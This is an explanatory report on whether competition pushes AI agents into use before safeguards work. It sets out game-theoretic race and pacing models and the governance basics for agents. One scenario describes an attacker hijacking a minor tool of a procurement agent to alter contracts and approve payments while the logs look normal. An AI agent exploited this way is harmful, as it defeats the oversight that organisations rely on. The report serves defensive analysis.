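# Competition and the timing of AI agent deployment

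## What agent systems are and what it means to deploy them too early

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that carries out a task over many steps with limited human direction. Companies and public bodies use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, and a few have begun to link agents so that one hands its work to the next. The developers that train the models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compete to build and sell these systems. The organisations that use agents in their own operations compete too, each hoping to get the savings before its rivals do. Does this competition push agents into use before the people running them can monitor them, limit what they do and rely on the results? And is it safer to hold the complicated systems back until the simple ones work well?

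### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word. On its own, the model only produces text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish an agent from a model by a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. Ordinary software runs this loop by turning the model's text into actions, such as a database query or an email, and feeding the results back to the model as text. Other software supplies the tools and a memory of earlier steps.

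A manager at a furniture maker that keeps running out of screws might tell a purchasing agent to keep the workshop stocked. The agent queries the stock database, which shows 2,000 screws left. The model generates a plan to compare suppliers, and the agent fetches price lists. When one supplier's site fails to load, the agent tries another, and it eventually drafts an order. Nobody specified those steps in advance. In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the sequence and the model only carries out each stage. The agent can handle more unexpected events than the workflow, but its behaviour is harder to predict.

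Suppose the furniture maker adds a checking agent, which compares each order with the budget and the list of approved suppliers, and a payment agent, which pays the invoice. It now has a multi-agent system, which is a group of agents that pass work, messages or results to one another. One agent's output must be able to change what another agent does, even if only through a shared file, so three agents running separately in three departments would not count.

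Each link between agents can also pass on errors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A procurement agent accepts the number and places rush orders at premium prices. A checking agent might catch the error, but if it runs on the same model as the forecasting agent, it may well misread the chart in the same way. More agents can also help, since having several vote on an answer sometimes cancels out individual mistakes. Adding agents could therefore make a system more or less dependable, and the only way to find out which is to test it.

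Systems of this kind were still unusual in mid-2026. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted for the 2026 report had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent splits up a job and hands the pieces to others.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is being able to do a task. Reliability is doing it correctly and within bounds every time, across repetitions and changed conditions.

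Suppose two purchasing agents each get 80% of test orders right. Agent A gets every domestic order right and fails on all orders in a foreign currency, which make up a fifth of the test. Agent B has an 80% chance of getting any given order right. The furniture maker can use Agent A now by sending foreign-currency orders to a person, but would need someone to check every order Agent B handles.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a measure that separates the two. An evaluator runs each task many times to find its success rate *p*, then averages (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A therefore scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.36. An agent that failed every time would also score 1, so consistency is worth having only alongside capability.

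Rabanser and colleagues count consistency as one of four parts of reliability. Robustness means that performance holds up when a tool times out or a date arrives in a different format. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, so that people know when to step in. Safety here means only that the damage stays small when the agent fails. They treat all four as independent of capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be reliable within its limits.

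The distinction matters more as volume grows. An agent that gets each order right 95% of the time will usually do well in a demonstration, but if its errors are independent, it has only about a 36% chance of getting twenty orders in a row right. A demonstration takes an afternoon, while measuring reliability takes many repeated runs under varied conditions, and a company in a hurry might cut that work short.

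### Basic governance

Even a reliable agent needs supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, contains a very long list of recommended practices. Most of what an ordinary organisation needs comes down to five things:

- An inventory. The organisation keeps a register of its agents, compares it regularly with what is actually running, and denies access to any agent that is not on it.
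- Limited permissions. Each agent gets only the access that its task requires, so the payment agent can pay approved invoices but cannot edit the list of suppliers.
- Logs and monitoring. Software records what each agent did and with which tools, in files that the agents cannot alter, and flags unusual behaviour while there is still time to act.
- A way to stop. Staff can interrupt an agent in the middle of a task and, where possible, reverse what it has done.
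- Someone answerable. A named person or team answers for each agent's actions and for the limits on it.

These depend on one another more than the list suggests. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to accept its outputs without checks. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The organisation's logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's own identity. An organisation can have safeguards that don't work, and agents make this more likely because they can act faster than people can review.

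The agencies call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". Almost anyone can now start an agent, but Reid and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should decide whether to deploy agents based more on "governance readiness", their ability to keep up with the agents they run, than on technical skill.

### Three decisions, two races

Arguments about slowing AI down often run together three separate decisions.

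One decision is how fast to develop a model, meaning when to begin the next round of training and how much computing power to use. Another is when to use the model internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The third is when to deploy the system externally. The developer chooses when to release a model or agent, and each deploying organisation then chooses when to put it into use.

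A company can be slow on one of these and fast on another. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a company essay excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Delaying pretraining does not take existing agents out of service. Pausing general release keeps new models from most customers, but does not by itself stop the developer's staff from using them.

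Internal use is easy to overlook because outsiders cannot see it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often run internal versions with fewer safeguards and much wider access, including the ability to change code and launch training runs. A company can therefore set a cautious release date and still make early, risky use of the system internally.

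Developers and deploying organisations also face different competitors. Developers compete with one another for customers, talent and the technical lead. Stix and colleagues argue that a developer whose models speed up its own research could extend its lead. If so, competition would push developers towards early internal use, and might even lead them to release less, so counting public launches would miss some of the competition. Deploying organisations compete within their own industries, as the furniture maker does with other furniture makers. Such a company can deploy too early without using the newest model, for example by connecting a payment agent before anyone has reviewed its permissions.

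Many people in the industry expect competition to make companies less careful. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, predicted that market pressure would lead firms to release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was probable. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a warning from the publisher and software company Wolters Kluwer that some vendors may "cut corners or skip steps" to stay competitive. These are opinions, the second from a firm talking about its own market, so they are a reason to test the hypothesis but only weak evidence for it.

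Competition could also have the opposite effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial rivalry can drive a "race to the bottom", but says that good practices spread too, because job candidates and customers favour companies that have them and rivals then copy those companies. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the competitors, so he has an interest in this account. The mechanism is still plausible, which is a reason not to assume the direction of competition's effect in advance.

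### What "too early" means

Here, a system counts as deployed too early if it is in use before a named safeguard that its operator considers necessary is working. This definition is narrower and more useful than ordinary usage, which is nearly impossible to test because people tend to call a deployment too early once it has gone badly. The operator is whoever runs the system, so a developer is the operator of the agents it uses internally.

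Checking a case therefore requires knowing when use began, which safeguard the operator had named as necessary, and when that safeguard started to work. Suppose the furniture maker's own rules require a person to approve any payment above $5,000. The payment agent goes live in March, but the approval step does not work until May. The system is in use too early for those two months, whether or not a bad payment goes through.

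This definition does not test whether an operator's standards are high enough. A company that considers no safeguard necessary can never meet the definition of deploying too early, however reckless it is, so the test will miss some of the worst cases. But outsiders can apply it without first agreeing on how much safety is enough.

The definition does not cover causes either. The approval step might be missing because a rival was about to launch, or because staff found it annoying. Suppliers also build agents into everyday office software, so some organisations acquire them almost by default. Competition is to blame only if the operator would have waited longer, or done more safety work, without a rival. This is what racing means here, and it is much harder to establish than a missing safeguard.

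### Simple-first deployment

One proposed remedy is to hold back multi-agent or more autonomous systems until simpler ones have met a stated standard of reliability. The furniture maker would run the purchasing agent alone, with a person approving and paying for each order, and connect the payment agent only after, say, 1,000 orders with no serious error. A condition like this, set in advance, is called a gate. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advises starting with lower-risk uses. A related idea for developers is pacing, which means deliberately slowing development or release so that safety work can keep up.

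Simple-first deployment sounds like common sense, but it rests on two assumptions, and either could be false.

The first is that lessons from simple systems carry over to complex ones. Some surely do. Every multi-agent system inherits the faults of its individual agents, so a purchasing agent that misreads charts alone will also misread them when working with other agents. Registers, permissions and logs are reusable too. But Reid and colleagues warned in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Agents can reinforce one another's errors, lose information in a handover, or each pursue a sensible goal with a bad combined result. An operator who has seen the purchasing agent place a thousand correct orders still doesn't know whether the checking agent will approve a bad one. If most of the danger lies in how agents interact, the operator will spend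 the waiting period learning about the lesser risks.

The other assumption is that rivals do not cancel the benefit of waiting. Whether they do depends largely on who would bear the harm. A wrong payment costs the furniture maker its own money, so if it avoids the mistake by waiting, it benefits whatever other furniture makers do, though it may lose some sales in the meantime. When a model endangers the public, however, rivals can cancel the benefit. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them holds back a dangerous model and another soon releases something comparable with weaker safeguards, the public gains a few months at most, and may end up worse off if the careful company has lost its influence over the rest. Waiting could still help if the extra time produces safety work that everyone can use, or if rivals slow down as well.

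### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models of races and of waiting can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, such as how large a prize must be before a competitor gives up its caution, but not whether real companies fit those assumptions. Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because a researcher can add a rival and watch whether people take less care, but the stakes in a laboratory are small and the participants are usually not executives. In natural experiments, competition changes for reasons outside the researcher's control. The stakes are real, but the effect of competition is harder to separate from other differences between the cases compared.

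Reliability tests that run single agents and groups on the same tasks give the most direct evidence of whether lessons about single agents carry over to groups, because they show whether reliable agents form a reliable group. The results may hold only for the tasks and models tested, and models change quickly. Surveys and audits can show how many organisations deploy agents "too early", meaning without the safeguards they say they need. They rarely show why, and surveys also depend on honest answers from people who may not know how many agents they have.

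Records of what companies did when safety work conflicted with a release date are the closest we have to direct observation of the trade-off. However, companies choose what to disclose, and it is easier to announce a delay than to admit cutting corners. Incidents can prove that a particular safeguard was missing when something went wrong, but they are little help in estimating how often that happens without a count of the agents that ran without trouble.

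## Models of why competitors move sooner than they would alone

Competition can cause an early release even when every firm involved understands the risks perfectly well, and a small game shows how.

### A game with two firms

In a simple example with invented numbers, two firms have each built an agent that handles customer refunds. Each can release it now or wait a quarter to finish the monitoring that would catch bad refunds. The market is worth 100. If both release at the same time, they get 50 each, but a firm that releases early and alone gets 80 and leaves its rival 20. An early release costs the firm an expected 15 in incidents. It also costs the rival 10, because customers who read about one company's faulty refund agent trust the other's less.

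| A firm's own payoff | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Release now | 80 − 15 = 65 | 50 − 15 − 10 = 25 |

A firm that releases now earns 65 instead of 50 if its rival waits, and 25 instead of 10 if its rival also releases. Each firm does better by releasing now whatever the other does, so both release and earn 25 each, though they would have earned 50 each if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm with the whole market to itself would wait, since an early release would cost it 15 and gain it nothing.

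Moving early gains a firm 30 points of market whether or not its rival waits (80 instead of 50, or 50 instead of 20). It is therefore the better choice as long as the firm expects to lose less than 30 from incidents. If the expected loss were 35, a firm whose rival waits would earn 45 by releasing now and 50 by waiting, and a firm whose rival releases would earn 5 by releasing now and 10 by waiting. Both firms would then wait, even without an agreement or a regulator.

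Each firm ignores the 10 its rival loses when deciding whether to release early, and it would ignore harm to the public too. If each early release did 500 worth of harm to bystanders who had no way to sue, the firms would behave the same way.

### What a head start is worth

The threshold of 30 comes entirely from the 80/20 split. With a 60/40 split, moving early gains only 10, and an expected loss of 15 is enough to make both firms wait. So whether firms move early depends heavily on how much of the market a head start wins.

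The best data on how quickly AI models lose sales to newer ones come from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). It tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. The typical frontier version, defined as one in the top tenth for capability when it arrived, lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer versions from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost.

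This suggests that 80/20 overstates the early mover's lasting advantage, because its extra share would soon start to shrink. But a developer that waits would lose share too. Zhang and colleagues attribute a version's loss of share to improvements in rival models, which continue whether or not the version is on sale. On that reasoning, a model that sat finished and unimproved for twelve weeks might launch with about half the share it could have had. The proportional loss in sales would be smaller, because the whole market was growing about twelvefold a year.

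OpenRouter's customers are also the ones who can switch most easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts aren't in the data and probably switch more slowly. A retailer might keep a refund agent for years once it is connected to its payment systems, which would make 80/20 more believable.

Firms can also choose among many release dates, not just now or next quarter. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026, preliminary draft) models two firms whose products get better and safer the longer they work on them. Both firms would like to wait for the ideal date, but each would rather release a day before the other, so the release date keeps moving earlier. It stops moving when releasing a poor product first is worth no more than releasing a good one second. If the first firm gets 80% of the value and the second gets 20%, this happens when the product is worth a quarter of what it would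 be worth at the ideal date, since 80% of a quarter equals 20% of the whole. With a 60/40 split, it happens at two thirds.

Qi has both firms release at that moment, which conflicts with the draft's proof that either firm could break such a tie by releasing slightly earlier. A more plausible outcome is that one firm releases a poor product and the other follows with a good one, though one of them still releases much too early.

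### Trading safety for speed

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

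A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

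*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowing more about rivals generally makes a race more dangerous. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With two teams and the same values of μ and *e*, the average lead is a third, so the average risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this knowledge could make a race more or less dangerous overall,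 because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut safety drastically.

Firms can partly control enmity, because it depends on how much the loser misses out on. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits. If enmity starts at 1, the firms pledge half the prize, and they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the paper's formula gives an effective enmity of 0.625. A leader with a lead of 0.5 would then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5. In the refund game, this would be like moving from an 80/20 split towards 60/40.

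In all of these races a disaster hurts everyone. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, mostly consider the opposite case, in which a setback hits only the developer that skipped precautions. Developers in their model copy whichever behaviour earns more. If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, and there is a large prize close at hand, the results depend on the chance of a setback:

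- Above 78%, developers take precautions without any outside pressure.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off taking precautions, but they skip them.
- Below 33%, they skip precautions and are better off for it.

The last of these has no equivalent in the refund game, where an early release creates no value and only moves customers between developers. Real customers do benefit from getting a useful agent a quarter sooner. However, "better off" here refers to the developers' own payoffs, so a low risk to them could still be a bad trade-off for everyone else.

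### Racing or pacing

Real developers can watch one another and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. A firm that races for long enough will therefore exceed the threshold. To stay level with it, a firm must move at speed *g*, which is called pacing.

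The danger depends on *D*, the distance by which the more capable firm is ahead of the threshold. It takes the form of a hazard, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet:

λ(*D*) = 0 if *D* ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(*D*) if *D* > 0.

Here λ₀ is any sudden jump in risk at the threshold, and φ(*D*) is the part that can grow with distance. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A*₁ and a rival at *A*₂ earns profit at the rate

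π = exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂), with α greater than β.

A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by a smaller amount. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Start with both firms exactly at the threshold. If they slow from racing to pacing together, each gives up growth in its profits of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps eating into its profits. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", a single constant hazard that would make racing forever worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing one. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing its own. The comparison gives three cases:

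- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival raced on.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that pace together each earn 0.40 per unit of starting profit, while two that race each earn about 0.345. But a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival determined to race earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing.

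In this middle region, the outcome depends on what the firms expect each other to do, so a believable promise could change the outcome. In the refund game, a promise alone would have no effect because each firm would still gain by breaking it.

In this model, a mildly dangerous technology can end up doing more damage than a very dangerous one, because firms race with the milder technology until a disaster happens but may pace the more dangerous one and stay safe. Faster safety research also favours pacing, since a firm then gives up less growth by staying level. But if capability starts far enough ahead of safety, the leader would give up too much by waiting, so it races forever.

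### When rivals can't see each other

Developers often have better models than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. In the middle region, each firm paces because it knows that its rival will start racing if it catches the firm cheating. With a lag, a firm that cheats can race undetected for *L* units of time and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which the rival then responds too late to remove.

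In the same example, if the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, the paper's formula implies that a firm that cheats earns about 0.345 if its rival finds out at once and up to 0.417 if its rival never does. Pacing earns 0.40, so cheating earns more once the lag before the rival finds out passes about 0.6, where 1 is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Firms can't sustain pacing even with a very short lag in the region where racing is the only equilibrium, but they can pace whatever the lag when the effective hazard is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators report on models before deployment, which would shorten the lag.

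An important limitation of this version of the model is its assumption that hidden capability earns no profit and causes no risk until the firm deploys it. Developers use unreleased models internally, so the danger may begin well before then.

Openness helps here but hurts in the model of Armstrong and colleagues mainly because the firms here can respond to each other, so they use information about their rivals to catch cheating. The teams in the other model choose only once, and they use the information to decide how much safety to give up.

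Even then, more openness can help or hurt. In a companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops development can never restart. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain, because neither expects the other to respond by stopping in time. They also race if each thinks it too likely that its rival would never stop. But when the firms trust each other moderately, faster news can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither is willing to stop first.

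### How much faster do rivals go?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect. The model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Using more gets the lab to the end of the period sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys all three.

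The hazard has two parts. State hazard comes from keeping a model in use at its current level of capability, so it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, which may behave in ways that nobody can foresee, so it builds up with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge shrinks both. If *F* is capability and *S* is safety knowledge, then

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × (rate of increase of *F*)] × exp(−*S*),

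where *h* sets the state hazard and *k* the step hazard. A year of safety research at the model's normal rate cuts the hazard at each later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

Labs that go more slowly reach each level with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more months there. Gan uses "the value of a month" to mean the net reduction in total hazard when the labs take one month longer. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only add to the danger, so this value would be negative.

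In the model, when all three labs follow a common rule, the only loss from a month's delay is that profits arrive later, which Gan puts at 0.25%. The labs therefore keep delaying until another month would cut the hazard by less than 0.25%. A lab acting alone also loses some of its chance at the prize, worth another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. Because its two rivals carry on, its delay removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would. It will therefore wait only if a month of joint delay would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

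A racing lab therefore differs from a common rule in two ways. It is competing for the prize, and it counts the danger its speed poses to its own business but not to its rivals' businesses, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Removing each difference separately gives the following results. The 37-month figure comes from applying the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| What drives the labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
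|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if this is done first, but only 39% if the externality is removed first. The two forces multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

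One lab's restraint helps, but much less than a common rule. If one lab slows to the common-rule level of research, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction in risk is about 27% of what the common rule achieves. Safety improvements also lose some of their effect because labs respond by speeding up. In the cases Gan tests, this response by racing labs cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain from more productive safety research. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to lower risk somewhat without slowing anyone down.

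Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 18 months is not a prediction. Gan then assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and adjusts the strength of the contest until the labs in the model choose to do so. The conclusion that the contest matters a lot follows partly from this procedure, because the prize is the only remaining factor in the model that could make labs race that hard despite such danger.

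The procedure also fails in several cases. If a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes using half the computing power an equilibrium. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so an extra month of exposure adds more risk and waiting is less worthwhile. A lab would then prefer either to go at full speed or to almost stop. The fit also fails if state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the danger, or if a year's pause at the start would still leave a risk above about 49%.

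The model also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Later profits and the externality are then enough to push labs past the 50% mark, so none of the gap can be attributed to the contest. This is a serious limit, because the typical AI researcher in surveys Gan cites puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those estimates aren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff, so they may not be comparable, but the calibration is of little use to someone who thinks the danger is that small. At a full-speed risk of 25%, the model still works, but the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%.

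### More competitors

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

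When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they keep racing even though achieving AGI would, on average, leave the winner worse off. Dziuda explained the reasoning to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer as well as faster below that threshold, but more dangerous above it.

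The other models mostly agree about the effect of adding competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, however, extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In Gan's model, each lab may put less into research as more labs join, though total risk still rises in every case the paper calculates.

The models differ more on how rivals respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a firm convincingly commits to going slowly, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less than that.

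### How far the models apply to agents

Most of these models are about how fast to develop AI, and the loss they include is a catastrophe that ends the whole industry. Releasing a refund agent before its monitoring works will usually cause smaller losses that a firm can count and perhaps recover. Besides Qi's draft, one model of deployment is *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which two players choose when to deploy a technology that could ruin them both. Each player fully accounts for its own ruin but ignores the other's equal loss, so both deploy too early.

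Firms may also lose customers by releasing bad products. The refund game includes this in the expected loss of 15, but the catastrophe models mostly leave it out and assume that profits rise with capability. This probably makes their predictions too pessimistic for ordinary products. Buyers who can move to a better model within weeks can presumably leave just as quickly after an incident, so easy switching should increase a firm's losses from failure as well as from delay. However, Zhang and colleagues measured how buyers respond to capability and price, but not to failures. Customers also can't respond to failures they don't notice. An agent that overpays one invoice in fifty might go on doing so for a long time, and customers may not care at all if it harms strangers.

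Given these objections, the models don't support precise figures or a general rule about whether information makes a race safer, but the comparison from the refund game still holds. A firm moves early when a head start is worth more to it than the harm it expects to suffer, so competition does the most damage where the gain from being first is large and others bear most of the harm. Once a firm's own expected losses are high enough, it waits even if its rival doesn't. One firm's restraint also probably achieves less than the same restraint by every firm. The models can't show whether a real developer would move early or wait, since that depends on what it expects to gain and lose from a particular release.

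Organisations that only use agents look much less likely to race. A furniture maker that connects its payment agent a quarter before its competitors may save some clerical work, but it won't capture 80% of the furniture market. If the head start were worth two points of market share, the company would have reason to wait whenever its expected loss from connecting early was worth more than that. Rivalry is therefore a weak explanation when such a company connects the agent before its approval step works, unless managers badly overestimate the benefit of being first.

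## Models of when waiting makes a deployment safer

A company with a refund agent has to decide when to release it, even if the company has no rivals. Waiting a quarter costs the company a quarter's savings, and the benefit of waiting depends on where the knowledge it lacks would come from.

Some knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the agent. Researchers find better ways to test models, standards bodies publish rules for logging, and developers release models that make fewer mistakes. Other knowledge comes only from use. For example, a company may not discover that customers can talk its agent into paying a refund twice until one tries. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call the first kind learning by waiting and the second learning by doing. Delay helps if the important lessons come with time, but not if they come only from use, because a company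 that waits won't learn them.

### When time does the teaching

The best-known economic case for going slowly is a model by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each industry in an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is a chance μ that the new technology will turn out to be harmful. If it is, the harm comes to light at a random date, at a rate λ, and each industry that has switched has a chance η of being unable to go back. As long as nothing goes wrong, people grow more confident:

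rate of change of μ = −λμ(1 − μ).

In their example, the probability μ that the technology is harmful starts at 20%, and any harm takes 20 years on average to appear. If none has appeared, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. An industry should switch once its yearly gain exceeds μλη times its loss from being stuck with the new technology, so the least dangerous industries should switch first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if η is one half, damage is one to five times an industry's output, and the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one.

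If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth favours slower adoption in this model because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage, and an industry that cannot switch back continues to suffer that damage. A few years' delay also matters less when the benefits are growing quickly. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead favours earlier adoption.

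These dates aren't a guide for anyone buying an agent, because they depend heavily on the model's assumption that harm takes an average of 20 years to appear. If it took six months on average, the same formula would give full adoption in about four years in the slower-growth case. The model also assumes that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology, which supporters of early release dispute.

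### Waiting, piloting or deploying

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models an organisation that can deploy AI fully now, run a pilot, or wait. The model represents the usefulness of the AI on the market as a single number, the "frontier". At a second date, the organisation sees how far the frontier has advanced and, if it has not yet deployed, can deploy then or not at all.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
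|---|---|---|
| *m*₀ | The frontier today | 1 |
| *M* | The frontier at the second date, unknown today | varies |
| μ_M | The average of *M* | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| *k*₀ | The organisation's own skill at using AI | 0.8 |
| *A* | How much the task is worth | 1 |
| *I* | Cost of full deployment, which it can't recover | 2 |
| *d* | Skill gained by deploying fully | 0.2 |
| ℓ | Skill gained from a pilot | 0.4 |
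| *p* | Cost of the pilot | 0.12 |
| ρ | Share of later AI progress that a system installed today can absorb | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| δ | Value today of 1 earned at the second date | 0.95 |

An organisation with skill *k* using AI at level *m* earns *Akm* in each period. The three choices are therefore worth:

- Deploy: *D* = *Ak*₀*m*₀ − *I* + δ*A*(*k*₀ + *d*)[*m*₀ + ρ(μ_M − *m*₀)]
- Wait: *W* = δ × the average of max(*Ak*₀*M* − *I*, 0)
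- Pilot: *P* = −*p* + δ × the average of max(*A*(*k*₀ + ℓ)*M* − *I*, 0)

The "max" is there because an organisation that has not committed can decline to deploy if AI disappoints. More uncertainty about *M* therefore makes waiting and piloting more valuable, while the value of deploying now depends only on the average value of *M*.

Suppose that μ_M is 1.8 and ρ is 0.2. Deploying now earns 0.8 and costs 2, for a loss of 1.2. At the second date the system absorbs a fifth of the expected improvement of 0.8, which brings it to 1.16, and the organisation's skill has risen to 1. That is worth 1.102 after discounting, so *D* is −0.098. Tewari's other results use the same method, with a particular spread of possible values for *M*:

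| μ_M | ρ | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | **0.054** | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | **0.117** | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | **0.358** | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | **0.726** | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | **0.947** | 0.726 | 0.160 |

At an average of 1.8, the organisation should deploy now if its system can absorb at least 48% of later progress. An organisation that can swap in a new model without rebuilding its whole system has much less reason to wait.

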